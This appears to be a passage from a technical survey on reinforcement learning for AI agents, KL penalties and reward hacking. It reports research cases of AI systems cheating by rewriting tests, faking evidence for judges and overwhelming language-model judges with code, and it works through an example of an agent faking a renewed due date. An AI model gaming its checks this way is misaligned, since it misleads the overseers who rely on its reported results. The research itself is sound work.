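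When o4-mini could not solve a puzzle, it sometimes cheated. Khalifa and colleagues filtered its runs in the usual way, keeping those that passed the test. Cheating runs also passed, and they made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 demonstrations kept. Models that cloned these demonstrations hardly ever cheated. Reinforcement learning then rewarded passing the test, and by the end Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of the puzzles. The same model did not learn to cheat when trained by reinforcement learning without the cloning stage.

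The effect varied between models. Llama 3.1-8B almost never cheated, even after cloning the same demonstrations, while two of the eight models tested learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. In three smaller models, cheating began earlier when cheats made up 10% or 20% of 2,000 demonstrations than when they made up 5%. The method of cheating also seemed to come from the demonstrations. After cloning, Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done, whereas a smaller model trained without demonstrations changed the puzzle's target number.

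A low rate of misbehaviour after cloning is weak reassurance, because feedback can reinforce the misbehaviour that remains. Human recordings may contain shortcuts, such as typing a made-up phone number to get past a compulsory field. If a script checks only that the form went through, it counts the shortcut as a success. Feedback will then make the shortcut more common if trying to enter the real number fails more often, for instance because the agent has to find it in an old email.

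An agent also inherits faults from the text its language model learned from. Nakano and colleagues warn that GPT-3's biases affect what WebGPT searches for and which passages it keeps, and that WebGPT usually accepts the assumptions in a question. In an example they picked to show a failure, the question was whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, and WebGPT's answer was that the power of thought can make a wish come true. WebGPT did better on a question about breaking a mirror. GPT-3's answer was seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT's answer included the risk of a cut. Nakano and colleagues credit such improvements to the search engine's filtering and to their instructions to prefer reliable sources.

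### Evidence chosen or created for the judge

Contractors judged WebGPT's answers by their references. This made their work easier, but it also rewarded the model for choosing references the contractors would find convincing, even if these gave an unfair picture of the evidence. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this when WebGPT accepted the assumptions in a question, and they expected the problem to grow with more capable models and more subjective questions. One remedy they suggest is debate, in which models look for evidence both for and against a claim.

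Nakano and colleagues also considered that a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. No demonstrator had done this, but reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behaviour if the model ever tried it by chance. They considered the actual risk very low because WebGPT couldn't submit forms. For more capable models, they wanted stronger proof of safety before allowing web access, even during training, and suggested tripwire tests to catch such behaviour early.

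Later web agents could fill in forms, and some did change their surroundings to make a task easier. Vattikonda and colleagues gave their agents administrator rights on WorkArena's office software. One task was to order equipment through a catalogue. An agent instead edited its homepage to add a direct link to the order form. This still met the success condition, which did not cover side effects. The link did not fake any evidence, unlike the imagined Wikipedia edit, but it remained after the run ended, and similar changes caused later agents to fail.

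### Human behaviour as a starting belief

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that, with the penalty, the best policy is the reweighted clone described earlier, $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{clone}}\,e^{\,r/\beta}$. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whatever scores highest, even if many other outputs are nearly as good.

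This formula has the form of Bayes' rule, which combines a starting belief with new evidence. Here the clone is the starting belief, or prior, about how to act, and the reward $r$ is the evidence. A smaller $\beta$ gives the evidence more weight. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole run.

Suppose the library refuses to renew the book because another reader has reserved it. An honest agent reports this, and a judge that looks for a new due date in the final screenshot gives it 0. The agent could instead alter the page in its own browser so that it displays a new date, which would earn a 1. If the clone does this once in 10,000 runs and is honest otherwise, the formula gives:

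| $\beta$ | Chance of faking the date | KL divergence from the clone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | below 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.07% | below 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 5.7 |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 9.2 |

The fake goes from rare to usual as $\beta$ falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The last column cannot exceed 9.2, because making an action certain requires a divergence of only $\log(1/q)$, where $q$ is the action's probability under the clone. The largest WebGPT model trained by reinforcement learning reached a divergence of about 12 from its clone, which is enough to make a policy always do something that the clone did once in 160,000 runs.

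The formula also explains why inherited habits persist. Renewing one book and renewing every book earn the same reward, so the odds between them stay at four to one, whatever the value of $\beta$. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) makes the same point about cheating, arguing that the penalty holds a model to its original mix of honest and dishonest answers among those the checker accepts. The penalty therefore helps only if training would otherwise make that mix worse. In one experiment, training had made cheating rarer than in the original mix, and accuracy was 97.8%. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 undid that reduction, and accuracy fell to 82.1%.

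Korbak and colleagues point out that a developer can also rule out some behaviour by giving it a probability of 0 and keeping the relative probabilities of everything else unchanged. This would stop the faked date at any $\beta$, but only if someone had thought to forbid it and software could recognise it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little help with practical choices such as the size of $\beta$. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training at the same distance from the starting model.

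### Can an agent stay close to the clone and still act unlike any person?

The clone is only an estimate of how people behave, and the penalty measures only the agent's distance from the clone. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this makes the penalty unreliable for advanced agents. If no demonstrator would ever fake the date but the clone does so once in 10,000 runs, an agent that behaves exactly like the clone has a KL divergence of 0 from it. The agent's divergence from the demonstrators is infinite, because it sometimes does something they never do.

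Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the demonstrators' behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program acts like the demonstrators until some event that has never happened, such as the first screen to show the year 2030, and then maximises the reward. No recording contradicts this program, so the imitator cannot rule it out. If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the program has at least $2^{-20}$ times the weight of the same program without the switch. An agent can therefore start maximising the reward after the event while its KL divergence from the imitator stays at no more than about 14 nats, however long it continues.

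Collecting more recordings hardly helps, because new events keep occurring and some of them are always simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly. They assume that the reward is imperfect and that getting close to the maximum reward would be harmful, for instance because the agent has taken control of the reward.

They tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation with another copy of the model, which played the student. A sentiment program scored the student's replies, and more positive replies earned the agent a higher reward. The agent had a fixed budget of KL divergence for the whole conversation. With a budget of 20, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. The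 agent also changed its line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation.

With a budget of 10, the agent was less consistently silent. That budget is enough for the agent to always do something the original model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student. When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it rated the original model's teacher above the budget-10 agent about 85% of the time and above the budget-20 agent 89% of the time.

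Most of the divergence came at the start, when the agent switched to silence, and staying silent then added little. Developers should therefore look at the total divergence over a run, as Cohen and colleagues recommend, rather than the average per word. On a long computer task, an average of 0.05 per step adds up to 15 over 300 steps, which is enough to make certain something the clone would do once in 3 million runs.

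The ideal imitator in the theorem cannot be built, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. The proof requires a behaviour to be simple because it scores well. Silence did score well, but that isn't why it was simple. The experiment does show that a modest budget can permit strange behaviour when it is simple and the reward favours it.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps several plausible models of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one model gives faking the date a probability of 0, so does the imitator, and no agent with a finite penalty can do it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. Under the theory's assumptions, requests for help become rare over time.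 However, nobody has a practical version for large models, and Cohen and colleagues accept that staying near human behaviour may also prevent an agent from performing at the highest level.

This caution conflicts with the search for better starting policies. PostBC is designed to make rare actions more probable, which also reduces the KL penalty for harmful actions in unfamiliar situations.

### Rewards with extreme errors

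The size of the reward's errors matters too. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat a reward as the sum of an output's true value and an error. They prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare, a policy can stay arbitrarily close to the clone and earn an enormous average reward without any gain in true value.

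A policy can gain points while keeping its KL divergence small by very occasionally producing an output with a huge error. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds $t$ points is $1/t^3$. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion outputs. These errors average 1,500 points, so a policy that produces one in every hundred outputs gains about 15 points on average, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. A policy that instead produces an error above a million once in every 100,000 outputs also gains about 15 points, with a divergence of only 0.0003. If the errors were light-tailed, with a chance of $e^{-t}$ of exceeding $t$, producing an error above 1,000 once in a hundred outputs would give a divergence of about 9.9.

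More reassuringly, Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true value, and that value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises it without limit. They examined two reward models for text and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for outputs with unusually high scores, the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 to the KL divergence and less than 0.03 points to the average score. A stronger search might find worse errors. In practice, errors are also probably related to the true value, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why preference training has worked.

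A reward with a fixed maximum prevents this particular failure. Many computer-using agents train on a score of 0 or 1, so their judge can be wrong by at most one point. But the faked due date earned only one point, and a small enough $\beta$ still made the agent almost certain to fake it. A fixed maximum limits how much one error can add to the average reward, but not how often the agent exploits the error.

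### Reward gaming in computer-using agents

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurement of reward gaming in desktop agents. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on OSWorld tasks involving Chrome, presentations and the operating system. In each experiment, one judge supplied the reward, while OSWorld's scripts scored the same runs. If the judge's approval rate rises much faster than the scripts', the agent has probably learned to satisfy the judge without doing the task. The table shows how both rates changed over 75 training steps, and the scripts' scores on separate test tasks.

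| Source of the reward | Rise in judge's approval rate | Rise in scripts' approval rate | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's scripts | 16.0 points | 16.0 points | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 31.6% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 25.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.1% |

The scripts did not confirm 25 points of the improvement that CUAJudge reported. The scripts also make mistakes. When people reviewed 71 disagreements between scripts and a different judge on another set of runs, they sided with the judge in 48. But steady errors in the scripts would not explain why CUAJudge approved fewer runs than the scripts at the start of training and many more at the end.

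*Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that fooled the language model checking its text in a set of simulated apps. During reinforcement learning, the agent began putting increasingly complicated code into text meant for the user. The code overwhelmed the judge, which then approved failed runs.

None of these experiments shows whether a KL penalty would have reduced the gaming. Wan and colleagues used no penalty in any of their training runs. Vattikonda and colleagues dropped the penalty after early tests in which it slowed training and did not improve performance, but they do not report its effect on shortcuts. Neither group compared gaming with and without a cloning stage.

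In experiments with other language-model tasks, a KL penalty sometimes helped against gaming but was not a dependable defence. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried penalties from 0 to 0.1 while training Llama 3.1-8B with a weak judge, and evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar gaming at every setting. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a KL penalty generally worked better than no restraint, and that penalising large gradients during training usually worked better still.

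The evidence for improving the judge is more consistent. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used medical and science questions, one judge agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time and another 92%. The model trained with the weaker judge got worse after step 200, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. The Gaia2 team stopped the code trick by adding a check on the style of the agent's text. For computer use, training with the *VeriCUA* judge, which inspects the software itself, raised task success by 3.2 points overall and by 5.4 points on unfamiliar tasks involving several applications. Such a judge could reload the library's page and find that the due date had never changed.
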